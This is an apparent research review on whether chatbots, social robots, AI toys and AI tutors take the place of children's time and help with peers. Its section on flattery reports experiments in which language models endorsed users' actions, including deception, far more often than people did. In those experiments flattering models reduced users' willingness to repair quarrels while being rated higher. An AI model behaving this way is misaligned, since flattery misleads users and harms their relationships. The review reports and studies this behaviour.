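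The best experiment on what makes older children want to confide in a chatbot varied how the chatbot talked. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Every participant read two conversations in which a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project. In one, a relational chatbot says "I care", tells her it is proud of her and promises "I've got your back no matter what happens". Rules against chatbots posing as friends aim to stop this sort of claim. In the other, a transparent chatbot is also kind, but it mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about what many students experience. In both conversations, the student decides by the end to speak to her group.

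The young people rated both chatbots on scales from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the two styles seemed similarly helpful, because the gap in helpfulness wasn't significant after they adjusted for characteristics such as age (p = 0.082). This is doubtful, since the raw gap is larger than the one for trust, which was significant. With 284 readers rating both chatbots, the raw gap in helpfulness would also be at least three standard errors from zero, whatever the correlation between the two sets of ratings. The readers probably found the warmer chatbot more helpful, so a company that chose the plainer style might lose some users.

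Among the young people who expressed a preference, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Parents choosing for their child also favored the relational chatbot, but less strongly (53% to 29%). Parents who pick an app for their children may therefore not offset the appeal of a relational style.

Young people who preferred the relational chatbot scored about half a standard deviation lower on family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one (46.6 against 51.9, on a scale with a standard deviation of 10), and they were more anxious (51.3 against 44.9). Parents rated this group's peer relationships about four points lower than those of young people who liked both chatbots equally, but not reliably lower than those of the group that preferred the transparent one. Only about 35 young people preferred the transparent chatbot, so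 comparisons with them are uncertain. The pattern fits the compensation theory's prediction about who is drawn to a new technology, but the experiment didn't test whether those people benefit from it.

The participants read somebody else's conversation for a few minutes, so the results concern first impressions. The two scripts also differ in more than the chatbot's manner. The student says "Today was awful" in one and "Today wasn't good" in the other, which makes the first conversation more emotional before the chatbot replies. Only the transparent chatbot suggests that the classmates may have overlooked her ideas unintentionally. Banerjee and colleagues found that recognising unintended offence affects how well liked a child later becomes, so the transparent chatbot, though cooler, taught this part of understanding other people better.

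### Flattery and the repair of quarrels

The relational chatbot took the student's side without asking what her classmates thought. Language models often do this, and experiments with adults have tested how it affects conflicts between people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first compared how 11 leading models and people responded to the same kinds of personal dilemma. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

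They then ran two preregistered experiments with 1,604 adults. In one, participants talked live with a model about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked with a sycophantic model were more convinced afterward that they were in the right, and less willing to try to repair the relationship, than those whose model was less flattering. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings would therefore tend to make it more flattering.

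This is the strongest laboratory evidence that a chatbot can affect relationships without taking time from them. A girl who is sure that every argument was her friends' fault gets less out of an hour with them. But the participants were adults, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised or whether the friendship survived. The experiments also compared two kinds of AI with each other, not with human friends. Friends often tell people they were right in a quarrel too, so the experiments don't show that a chatbot gives an eleven-year-old worse advice than her best friend would.

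The effect may be larger in children than in adults, because children have had less practice at seeing a dispute from the other side. The rejected pupils in Banerjee and colleagues' study were already falling behind in understanding social blunders, and a chatbot that confirmed each grievance could make it harder for such a child to be accepted again. But the effect may also be smaller, because classmates meet again the next morning whether or not either has apologised, and a teacher or parent may step in, whereas adults can avoid each other for years.

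The experiments also support designing chatbots that are warm without simply agreeing with the child. In Kim and colleagues' script, the relational chatbot comforted the student and still encouraged her to talk to her group. A designer could also have it ask how the others saw the project. *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics* (2026), from Australia's ADM+S Centre, describes a pilot project that helps primary-school pupils recognise a voice chatbot that always agrees with them. That may be worth teaching, but the Uppsala results are a reason not to rely on it alone. Nearly all the eight-year-olds there knew that the AI could make mistakes, and they still took about 70% of their questions about other people to it.

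## Social robots and talking toys in use

In a laboratory, a child usually meets a machine only once, while it is new, and with no other children in the room. Some researchers have instead left robots in nurseries, schools and homes for weeks, or watched children play with talking toys that families can buy. The older studies used robots with scripted or limited behaviour, while those from 2026 mostly used toys that run on language models. Few of these studies recorded how the children treated each other, which is needed to test step 2.

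### Toddlers and QRIO

Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), researchers at the University of California, San Diego, brought a small humanoid robot called QRIO into a nursery class of toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. The robot could dance, giggle and turn its head, and it visited 45 times over five months. According to Live Science's *Key Found to Making Robots Human-Friendly*, the researchers chose this age because children that young have no preconceptions about robots and communicate by touch as much as by speech. Each visit lasted about 50 minutes and ended when the battery ran low and the robot lay down to "sleep", according to The Financial Express' *Why a child befriends his robot* (2007). The class spent about 37 hours with the robot in total.

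Scientific American reports that the researchers let QRIO use its full range of behaviour for the first 27 visits, had it do little but dance for the next 15, and restored the full range for the last three. Four people separately rated how well the children and the robot were interacting. The ratings rose during the first phase, fell when the robot became repetitive and recovered at the end. Novelty alone can't explain this pattern, because the robot was newest on the first day, before the ratings rose.

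The paper's abstract, reprinted on MindBlog (2007), concludes that by the end of the study the toddlers treated QRIO "as a peer rather than as a toy". Much of the evidence is about touch. The toddlers came to touch the robot mostly on its arms and hands, as they touched each other. The study had no comparison class, and the researchers measured how the toddlers treated the robot, not how much they played together. It therefore can't show whether gathering round the robot led toddlers to play together more or to ignore each other.

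### Robovie in the closet

Older children can say what they think a robot is. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) introduced 90 American children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, to Robovie, a wheeled robot with a head and two arms. In a 15-minute session, Robovie shook the child's hand, talked about an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball out of its way, complimented the child on "orange" shoes that were not orange, and played the guessing game I Spy with the child. It then asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave one.

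During the next round, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't had enough guesses. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that this hurt its feelings and it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put it in the closet anyway. The child then answered questions for 50 minutes.

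| What children thought | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| If I were lonely, I might like to spend time with Robovie | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| If I were sad, I might go to Robovie for comfort | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |

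Every child thought it was fine to put a broom in a closet, and 98% thought it would be wrong to do this to a person. Their judgments about Robovie fell somewhere in between. Only 3% said more than a word or two in its defense as the experimenter took it away. The others may have been deferring to an adult.

The answers about secrets and comfort matter most for functional displacement. One child didn't imagine going kayaking with Robovie, but could imagine sitting with it, "just talking to him about like your day". A child who did this might still go kayaking with her friends but tell them less. However, the questions were hypothetical, and the children answered them after 15 minutes with a robot that a hidden researcher controlled. Robovie therefore had a person's sense of timing, and 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling it. Two members of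 the research team had developed the robot.

Unlike the chatbots that worry Maheux and Clark, Robovie acted as if it had wishes of its own. It asked for help and for its turn, and objected to unfair treatment, and 81% of the children said they would feel a need to comfort it if it told them it was sad. So designers can build a machine whose apparent wishes children take into account. Kahn and colleagues didn't test whether children who feel sorry for a robot become kinder to their classmates. Designers could also use the same behaviour to keep a child playing, for example by making a toy beg not to be put away.

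### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

Children may confide in a robot because they think it has feelings. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Van Straten, Peter and colleagues tested whether telling children the truth weakens the bond. They had 144 children aged eight and nine meet Nao, a small humanoid robot common in schools. The children who were told that Nao lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness saw it as less alive and less like a person, and trusted it less, but they felt just as close to it as the others did.

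A second experiment by the same group, *The Wizard and I* (2022), involved 168 children aged seven to ten. The researchers told some of them that a person was operating the robot and hid this from the rest. Knowing about the operator made the robot seem less independent and less human to the children, but it did not change how close they felt to the robot or how much they trusted it.

So telling children the truth about the robot changed their beliefs about it more than their feelings toward it. This is not surprising, since children love stuffed animals they know aren't alive. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, young people felt less close to the transparent chatbot than to the relational one, but the transparent chatbot's script also left out the promises of care. The affectionate talk may therefore create the closeness, and a disclaimer may do little to undo it. Researchers could test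 this by varying the affectionate talk and the disclaimer separately. Each child in the robot experiments met the robot only once. A reminder repeated every day for a year might have a larger effect, or children might stop noticing it.

### How interest changes over weeks

A machine can displace much of children's time with friends only if they keep using it, and early robots often failed to hold their attention. Kanda, Hirano and colleagues (2004) put two English-speaking Robovie robots in a Japanese elementary school for about two weeks, where 119 first-graders and 109 sixth-graders could visit them. Children crowded around the robots in the first week, but most had lost interest by the second.

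In a later trial, Kanda, Sato and colleagues (2007) redesigned the robot to call children by name, show new behaviour to those who had spent more time with it, and confide personal matters to its most frequent visitors. Many children kept visiting it for two months. Many AI companions now have similar features, and a language model doesn't run out of new responses as a scripted robot does. The first trial is therefore weak evidence that children will soon tire of newer machines.

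Researchers have seldom watched for long enough to find out. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review of work with infants and toddlers, found 29 studies, mostly one child with one robot in a laboratory, and only one that observed children over a long period. Studies in schools have rarely kept a robot for more than a few days, according to Smakman, Konijn and Vogt (2022), in *Do Robotic Tutors Compromise the Social-Emotional Development of Children?*

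Smakman and colleagues interviewed nine Dutch primary-school teachers who already used robots in their lessons and had together supervised 2,660 children using them. The teachers thought the robots helped the children's social development, for example by making them more confident and more willing to help each other. They reported that only a few children, mostly young ones, had been afraid, and that novelty was part of the robots' appeal.

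These reports are reassuring about occasional use in class, but they aren't evidence about heavier use. Each child used the robot at most 16 times in ten weeks, for up to an hour each time, in sessions a teacher had arranged. Four of the teachers had supervised 2,340 of the 2,660 children, so they probably knew many of them only slightly. None of the teachers had measured the effects, and Smakman and colleagues recruited partly through robot companies' newsletters, which disappointed customers are less likely to read. The researchers warn that new problems could arise if children used robots daily without a teacher.

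In the best-known home study, Scassellati and colleagues (2018) placed a robot with the families of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month. For half an hour each day, the child, a caregiver and the robot did activities together, such as telling stories about emotions and working out another person's point of view. The robot adjusted the difficulty based on how well the child had done before. The children stayed engaged throughout. They also got better at joint attention (sharing a focus on something with another person) when they were with an adult and without the robot. Caregivers reported that the children needed less prompting and communicated more.

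The study had no comparison group, so the gains could have come from either the robot or the daily half hour with a caregiver. If they came from the time with the caregiver, the robot may have helped mainly by making that half hour happen every day. Other researchers have tried using robots to bring children together in the same way.

### Robots as go-betweens

Although a robot that talks to one child at a time competes with other children for her attention, a robot can also direct children's attention to each other. *A Social Robot Mediator to Foster Collaboration and Inclusion Among Children* (Gillet, van den Bos and Leite, 2020) reports a study of 39 children in Sweden, 13 of whom had moved there within the previous two years. The robot tracked how well the children were collaborating on a shared activity and adjusted its behaviour to draw in those who held back. With this robot, the newcomers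 became more outgoing, the other children collaborated more with each other, and the children behaved more prosocially afterwards. Because only 13 newcomers were split between two conditions, one or two unusually shy or talkative children could account for much of the difference.

In *"Stop. I See a Conflict Happening."* (2018), Shen, Slovak and Jung had 32 pairs of young children play in a room with a small robot. For some pairs, the robot pointed out quarrels over toys and suggested ways to settle them, while for the others it was present but didn't intervene. The pairs with the mediating robot were more likely to settle their quarrels constructively. By Piaget's reasoning, a robot helps two children more by prompting them to settle a quarrel themselves than by ruling on it as a parent might, because each then has to work out what the other will accept. The study didn't establish whether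 the children settled quarrels better once the robot had gone.

Teachers can achieve something similar with an ordinary classroom robot. Several of the Dutch teachers let shy children give a presentation with the robot, or made a child who was struggling socially the class's robot expert, who then taught the others as pupils do in a jigsaw lesson. *A child-robot theater afterschool program* describes a group project with five robots that ended in a theatre production. The children could program one robot's speech and movements. In these examples the robot gives children something to do together, so it hardly needs to be a good companion itself.

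Few of these studies recorded how much the children talked to each other, which would be the most direct measure of displacement. The evidence that robots can bring children together is promising but comes mostly from short sessions with small groups. It also comes from robots built to do this, while most commercial toys are built to talk to their owner.

### The Cambridge study of Gabbo

By one market estimate, companies sold 22 million AI toys in 2025. *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026) reports that hardly anyone had studied them. Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge looked for earlier research on such toys and young children and found seven studies, all published between 2019 and 2022, before language models became common. Only one of the toys studied was on sale, a penguin-shaped reading robot called Luka.

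Goodacre and Gibson published their own study in March 2026. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, they surveyed early-years staff, held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities, and filmed 14 children playing with a soft toy called Gabbo at children's centres in London. They chose areas with high levels of disadvantage. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. The children were three to five years old and the toy contained an OpenAI chatbot, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*.

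Gabbo responded badly to children's feelings. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy told him not to worry, because it was "a happy little bot", and asked what to talk about next. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* reports that the toy had misheard him as saying "you're sad". The researchers note that the reply may have signalled that his sadness was unimportant.

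The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026) describes another exchange. Charlotte, aged five, told Gabbo, the £80 toy, about her family and a heart she had drawn for them, and offered it a couple of kisses. When she then said she loved it, Gabbo replied with "a friendly reminder" to stick to "the guidelines provided", in language no five-year-old would understand. Gibson thinks a guardrail may have overcompensated.

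Gabbo also responded poorly to pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. When a child told it that it was time to sleep, it replied that it didn't sleep. Pretend play depends on both players accepting the pretence, and a parent or friend would probably have unwrapped the present. Vygotsky thought that children gain from inventing the rules of such games, but Gabbo's replies contradicted the children's rules. Manufacturers can probably fix this, since a language model can easily play a part when asked to.

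Gabbo's failures when several people were playing bear most directly on displacement. It couldn't always tell a parent's voice from the child's, and it sometimes didn't respond to children who interrupted it. Several children became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to be listening. A toy that can follow only one speaker works worse when a parent or sibling joins in. The researchers advise parents to keep AI toys in shared rooms and to join in the play, but this design discourages them from joining in.

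The children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Many of the parents and staff worried about such one-sided bonds. Goodacre stresses that the affection may simply reflect a vivid imagination. Children also kiss teddy bears, and the researchers did not film the same children with a silent toy, so it is unclear how much the toy's talking added to their affection.

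With 14 children, the study shows that these failures happen in a product families could buy, but not how often. If one child in 14 received a reply like Charlotte's, the true share in similar sessions could be anywhere from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 3. A problem that affected none of the 14 could still affect up to 19% of children. With so few children, the researchers could watch each one closely, and a survey would probably have missed the imaginary present. But they filmed the children at a centre with a parent nearby and did not follow them over time, so the study doesn't show whether children who own Gabbo spend less time with other children.

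The failures support step 4, because a toy that misses sadness and refuses an imaginary present teaches little about sadness or pretend play. But they also make step 2 less likely, because a frustrated child will put the toy down. If manufacturers build a toy that listens well and pretends convincingly, children may learn more from it but also spend more time with it instead of with each other.

Gibson suggests that Gabbo could have answered Charlotte warmly, told her it was only a toy and a bot without feelings like hers, and invited a hug. She adds that families would need to try this. If van Straten and colleagues' results apply to children this young, such a reply would give Charlotte a truer idea of the toy without making her feel rejected.

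### Groups of older children with talking toys

In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) observed children playing together with Gabbo and two similar toys, Grem and Grok. Eight children aged 6 to 11 took part in two sessions at the University of Washington in Seattle in October 2025. Each group of two or three children shared one toy, and an adult researcher sat with them.

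The children started by getting to know the toy, asking its name, birthday and favourite colour. One group kept a shared tally of what they had learned. When a boy said they knew three things about the toy, a girl called Ivy corrected him, because they had also found out that it had not heard of Taylor Swift. Ivy was disappointed that it had no phone number, because she wanted one "so it can talk to us whenever they want".

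Conversations soon broke down. The command to stop was the exact phrase "go to sleep", so when a boy called Elias said "go to bed", the toy kept talking. He said later that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". When children asked for music, the toys told them to use the company's app, which two boys described as advertising. When Nina asked for a story, the toy either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. She shook it, asked if it was awake and concluded that it didn't work. Three girls shouted, shook the toy and banged it to try to stop a song they disliked.

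The children dealt with these failures together. They suggested phrases to each other, took turns giving orders and, in one group, told the toy it was under arrest. The toy was a poor playmate, but trying to make it work gave them plenty to do together. The adults had trained to make sure every child could take part, and the children already knew each other and the researchers, so groups at home might get on less well. Observing the same groups with an ordinary toy would show whether the talking toy led them to talk to each other more or less.

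When the toys are hard to stop, they can also displace time with other children. A child who wants to play with her brother but doesn't know which words end the conversation keeps talking to the toy when she would rather be with him.

Most of the children who met Robovie thought it deserved fair treatment, whereas some of the children who played with Curio toys hit them. Robovie's hidden operator gave it prompt, fitting replies, while the Curio toys often did not respond to what children told them, so children's consideration for a machine may depend on how well it responds. The settings also differed. Kahn and colleagues interviewed children about their judgments, while Dangol and colleagues watched other children play, and children often test a toy by treating it roughly.

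In *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 76 children aged seven to nine at five elementary schools brought a favourite toy to a two-week workshop. They set the toy's job, personality, rules and voice on a screen, then talked with the character. They mostly gave their toys friendly personalities, supportive roles and rules about how to treat people. They then tested the toys, most often on the toys' identity and knowledge. When an answer didn't fit, they usually corrected it or asked again, and few went back to change the settings.

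If these choices reflect what children like, a company that gave children what they asked for would build the agreeable companion that Maheux worries about. But the children designed the toys in a lesson, and pupils are likely to choose polite rules in front of a teacher. The workshop also shows that children can use such a toy as a machine to build and check in class, which gives them reason to notice when it is wrong.

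### What parents would use it for

Parents decide when a child plays with a toy, so their plans affect what it would replace. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (2026), Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues interviewed ten American parents. They described an AI that joins in pretend play and showed the parents two storyboards of awkward situations. Eight parents feared that the AI would compete with human contact. One said, "You're never gonna have a conflict with your AI robot", which is close to Maheux's argument. Another suggested building in "healthy disagreements" so that a child who found other children difficult could practise handling conflict.

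The same parents also saw reasons to use it. Seven hoped that AI would make looking after children less tiring, four of them because it could keep a child busy while they did something else. Three said that pretend play wore them out. One thought AI would be better than putting on YouTube. But every parent interviewed had two children, and a child busy with the toy may not be playing with her brother or sister.

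Five parents imagined AI helping them play with their children, for example by suggesting the next part of a story when they ran out of ideas. One pictured his wife and both of his children playing in the same imagined world. To support this, a toy would need to follow several speakers, and Gabbo couldn't do that reliably.

Half of the ten parents opposed the idea overall. Nine had a graduate degree and seven had a household income of at least $150,000, so they are a poor guide to other families. Some of the parents in the Cambridge study, who lived in poorer areas of London and had seen their own child play with Gabbo, were more enthusiastic. One said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." The difference might be due to income, the children's ages, or the fact that the London parents had watched a real toy while the Americans had to imagine one.

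## Classroom studies of computer and AI tutors

An AI tutor takes up part of the school day, when most children have 20 or 30 classmates around them, whereas a talking toy competes for their free time. A ten-year-old who is stuck on a fractions problem might ask the girl beside her, argue with her about the answer, or explain the next question in return. If both girls can get every answer from a laptop, they have little reason to talk to each other.

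*Small Group and Individual Learning with Technology* (Lou, Abrami and d'Apollonia, 2001) describes how designers in the 1960s built most teaching programs for one pupil at a time, and how many teachers and parents feared that these would produce "social misfits". For a long time, though, pupils were kept together because they often had to share computers. American schools had one computer for every 125 pupils in 1984 and one for every ten by about 2000. Where every pupil has a laptop, they share only if a teacher or a designer makes them.

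### How an AI tutor works

A tutoring program breaks a problem into steps. To compare 3/4 with 5/6, a pupil enters a common denominator, converts each fraction and picks the larger. The program tells her at once if a step is wrong and gives a hint when she asks for one.

Many tutors also estimate what the pupil knows, often by a method called Bayesian knowledge tracing. Suppose the program starts by assuming a 40% chance that a pupil can find a common denominator. It assumes that a pupil with this skill answers wrongly 10% of the time, and that one without it guesses correctly 20% of the time. If she gets the first question right, the chance that she has the skill rises to (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%. The program also assumes, say, a 15% chance that a pupil without the skill learns it on each question, which raises the estimate to about 79%. A second right answer raises it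 to about 95%, a common threshold for moving on to a new topic. If she had got the first question wrong, the estimate would have dropped to about 22%, and the program would have set her more questions of the same kind.

Tutors built on language models add conversation, so a pupil can ask a question in her own words, and the company can instruct the model to coach her instead of giving the answer. Some systems also use more evidence than whether answers are right or wrong. In Krudy and Miller (2026), *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, the chief learning scientist at Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, says its software records whether pupils paused on a question or guessed.

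This design makes it harder for pupils to help each other, even if nobody intends that. The estimate describes one learner, so if two girls share a laptop, it can't show which of them understands denominators. Pupils who work at their own pace also end up on different topics, so a boy who is stuck may find that his neighbour finished that topic last week or won't reach it until next month.

### Recent trials of AI tutors

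Trials from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI reliably helps pupils while they are using it, but that the gains are smaller or less certain when they work without it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils assigned to Khan Academy's online maths exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, much the same as pupils gain from Khan Academy without AI. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports an exploratory trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by Google's model solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for pupils who chatted only with human tutors. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reports another study with the opposite result. According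 to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), Bastani and colleagues found that high-school pupils with an unrestricted assistant did better in practice but worse than pupils without AI in a later exam, and that a version with safeguards reduced that loss.

Few of these researchers looked at what happened between pupils. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a Stanford collection of more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. They describe the effect on pupils' emotional and social development as "largely unexamined". By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) had counted 52 papers with strong causal evidence in an update. We found no trial of an AI tutor in schools that recorded how much pupils talked to each other or tested their social skills afterwards. Collecting social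 data wouldn't be hard, since Banerjee and colleagues measured who was liked and disliked in a class by having each child click on a few faces in a photograph.

The Tennessee trial provides indirect evidence about displacement. The typical pupil sent Khanmigo a message on only a third of the days she practised, and in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* also reports that many students don't engage with AI tutors. So talking to Khanmigo hardly replaced conversation with friends. Any loss of time with other children would have come from practising alone. Pupils used the program during existing remedial maths sessions, so the loss depends on how much they had worked together in those sessions before.

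### Sharing a tutor

Children usually learn more with a partner than alone. Clearing House Unterricht's *Alone, in pairs, or in groups* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis by Tenenbaum and colleagues of 71 samples, with 7,103 pupils aged 4 to 18. The summary reports that pupils who worked with others outperformed those who worked alone by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.61).

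Computers seem to narrow the gap. Lou and colleagues combined 122 studies of 11,317 learners that compared using a computer in small groups with using one alone.

| Outcome | Groups compared with individuals (d) |
|---|---|
| Score on a test taken alone | 0.15 higher |
| Positive interaction with peers | 0.33 more |
| Attitude to classmates | 0.29 better |
| Perseverance | 0.48 more |
| Requests for help from the teacher | 0.67 fewer |
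| Speed | 0.16 slower |

The typical pupil in a group had more positive interactions with peers than about 63% of those working alone. Pupils working alone asked the teacher for help far more often, presumably because those in groups could ask each other. An AI tutor that answers questions would therefore mostly replace the teacher's help for a pupil working alone, but could replace the partner's help for a pupil in a pair.

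On tasks that groups completed together, the advantage of working in a group shrank and then reversed as the program gave more feedback. Groups beat individuals by 0.47 standard deviations with no feedback and by 0.29 with a little, but did worse than individuals by 0.24 with elaborate feedback. A language model gives far more elaborate feedback than any program of the 1990s, so pupils may find that a partner adds little. However, the finding rests on a small part of the research, and the type of feedback made no reliable difference to how well pupils later did on their own.

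Teachers also have to do more than tell pupils to work together. Groups that used a specific cooperative method outscored individuals by 0.21 on later tests, but groups that received only general encouragement did no better than individuals (−0.04). As in the cooperative learning trial in American middle schools, pupils benefited from a structure that made them depend on each other.

A program can supply that structure itself. Olsen, Rummel and Aleven (2019), in *It is not either or*, built a fractions tutor for pairs and tested it with 382 pupils in 18 fourth- and fifth-grade classes (roughly ages 9 to 11). Partners sat side by side, each with a computer showing the same problem. To build a fraction, one child could move only the numerators and the other only the denominators, so neither could finish alone. On other steps, the children answered separately, saw both answers, and had to agree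 on one before the program marked it. In some problems, they had to find and correct an imaginary pupil's mistake and write him some advice.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for three lessons with the tutor. Some pupils always worked in pairs, some always worked alone, and a mixed group looked for mistakes in pairs and practised routine problems alone.

| | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
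|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade, always in pairs | 22% | 46% | 24 |
| Fourth grade, always alone | 28% | 49% | 21 |
| Fourth grade, mixed | 31% | 69% | 38 |
| Fifth grade, always in pairs | 36% | 66% | 30 |
| Fifth grade, always alone | 55% | 74% | 19 |
| Fifth grade, mixed | 53% | 68% | 15 |

Fourth-graders in the mixed group learned much more than the others. They also made fewer than four errors per routine problem, compared with about 10 for those who always worked alone and 20 for those who always worked in pairs. Fifth-graders showed no such benefit. Their mixed group gained the fewest points and the pairs gained the most, but the pairs had started nearly 20 points behind and had more room to improve. Fifth-graders had already covered these topics in class, which may be why they needed less help from a partner.

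The fourth-grade result may be unreliable. Only seven fourth-grade classes took part, about two per condition, so one good teacher could account for much of the difference. The analysis allowed for differences between school districts but not between classes. The result does fit with Mullins, Rummel and Spada (2011), who found that working together on computer maths helped pupils understand concepts but not carry out procedures. Olsen and colleagues cite other studies in which pairs did no better than pupils working alone on either kind of task.

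Pairs completed fewer problems in the same time, so a school that judges its software by exercises completed would rate pair work lower. But pupils who had a partner enjoyed the lessons more. In fifth grade, those who always worked alone gave the sessions 49% of the maximum enjoyment score, compared with 73% for pairs and 70% for the mixed group.

Tablets recorded what each child said, but the researchers tested hypotheses about scores, errors, hints and interest. The study is therefore good evidence that pupils can share a tutor without learning less, but it did not test whether three days of working through fractions together made them better at dealing with each other.

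Test scores are a poor measure of how children interact with each other. In *Integrating Collaboration and Intelligent Tutoring Data*, Walker, Rummel and Koedinger had pupils tutor one another inside an algebra program and randomly assigned 62 participants to three versions of the activity. The three groups learned about the same amount but interacted differently, which algebra scores alone would not have shown.

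### Asking ChatGPT instead of a classmate

Pupils can stop asking each other for help even without an official tutor. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*, Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Eight used AI daily, seven used it occasionally, and two didn't use it. The study included no schoolchildren.

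Thirteen of the 17 students said that requests for help between students now often go through AI. A friend may paste in ChatGPT's answer or tell them to ask it themselves. One woman described passing a classmate's question to ChatGPT and handing back the answer. The classmate thanked her warmly, but she felt that "I did nothing". Another had never used AI, but whenever she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code it had written. This is functional displacement, in which the two students still talk, but the one asking no longer learns how her friend thinks, and the friend doesn't have to work out what the other has misunderstood.

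Eleven students had noticed effects on their community, such as isolation. Class group chats on Discord, a messaging platform, used to be busy with homework questions. In one student's newer classes, "we still have the Discord, but nobody really talks". A man who made no special effort to socialise said that relying on ChatGPT might leave him more isolated in his room, much like the loop Maheux describes in anxious children. Another student found help from friends more comforting but usually no longer worth the trouble of asking for. A third liked that with ChatGPT "you don't have to be polite", wonder if a person is in a hurry or read their tone, which is a small exercise in social cognition.

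Hou and colleagues call these accounts anecdotal. The interviewers asked whether AI had changed how students interact with peers, which invites people to think of ways it has. A quiet Discord could have other causes. Some interviewees also overstated the effect. One said that people had become less social but admitted that he had changed "only a little bit".

Getting help from AI may reduce contact with classmates less for some children than for undergraduates, and more for others. A university student mostly studies when and where she likes, so if she doesn't ask a classmate for help she may not speak to one all day, whereas a ten-year-old sits among her classmates for hours whether or not she needs help. But for a shy 12-year-old who has just changed schools, not knowing the homework may be the easiest excuse to message someone, and a chatbot takes that excuse away.

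Older pupils also hand over more of their work to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) tracked how long students spent on maths problems that AI can easily solve. After ChatGPT appeared, the time fell by 31.3% among high-school pupils and 9.0% among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change in fifth grade. It also fell among college students, but not when they were supervised, so they had probably been getting answers from AI rather than working faster. The study didn't measure whom pupils would otherwise have asked for help. If help from classmates is declining in the same way, the decline has probably been largest among teenagers.

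The closest thing to a trial of displacement also took place at a university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in several subjects. Students who had an AI tutor built into their course were 0.90 standard deviations less active in its online system, so the typical student with the tutor was less active there than about 82% of those without it. Their grades were also 0.37 standard deviations lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced existing learning activities. Course systems usually hold readings and assignments as well as discussion boards, so we can't tell from this measure whether students also talked to each other less.

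### Summit Learning and its protesters

Summit Learning was an online platform and curriculum that American public schools adopted in the 2010s. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic company of Facebook's founder and his wife, provided engineering support. According to Education Week (2018), Summit described its approach as a mix of self-directed learning, projects and a weekly one-to-one meeting with a teacher.

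In November 2018, about 100 students walked out of the Secondary School of Journalism in Brooklyn to protest against the program, which they said kept them staring at screens for too long. The school also had crashes and poor wifi, and one student couldn't log in for two months. Student Privacy Matters, a campaign group that opposed the program, said it left students with little human interaction or help from teachers. In Kansas, pupils in McPherson walked out of class and high-schoolers in Wellington held a sit-in a few months after their schools introduced the program, according to a news story carried by the National Education Policy Center. Parents organised in living rooms and churches, and one 16-year-old said she wanted to hand back her laptop.

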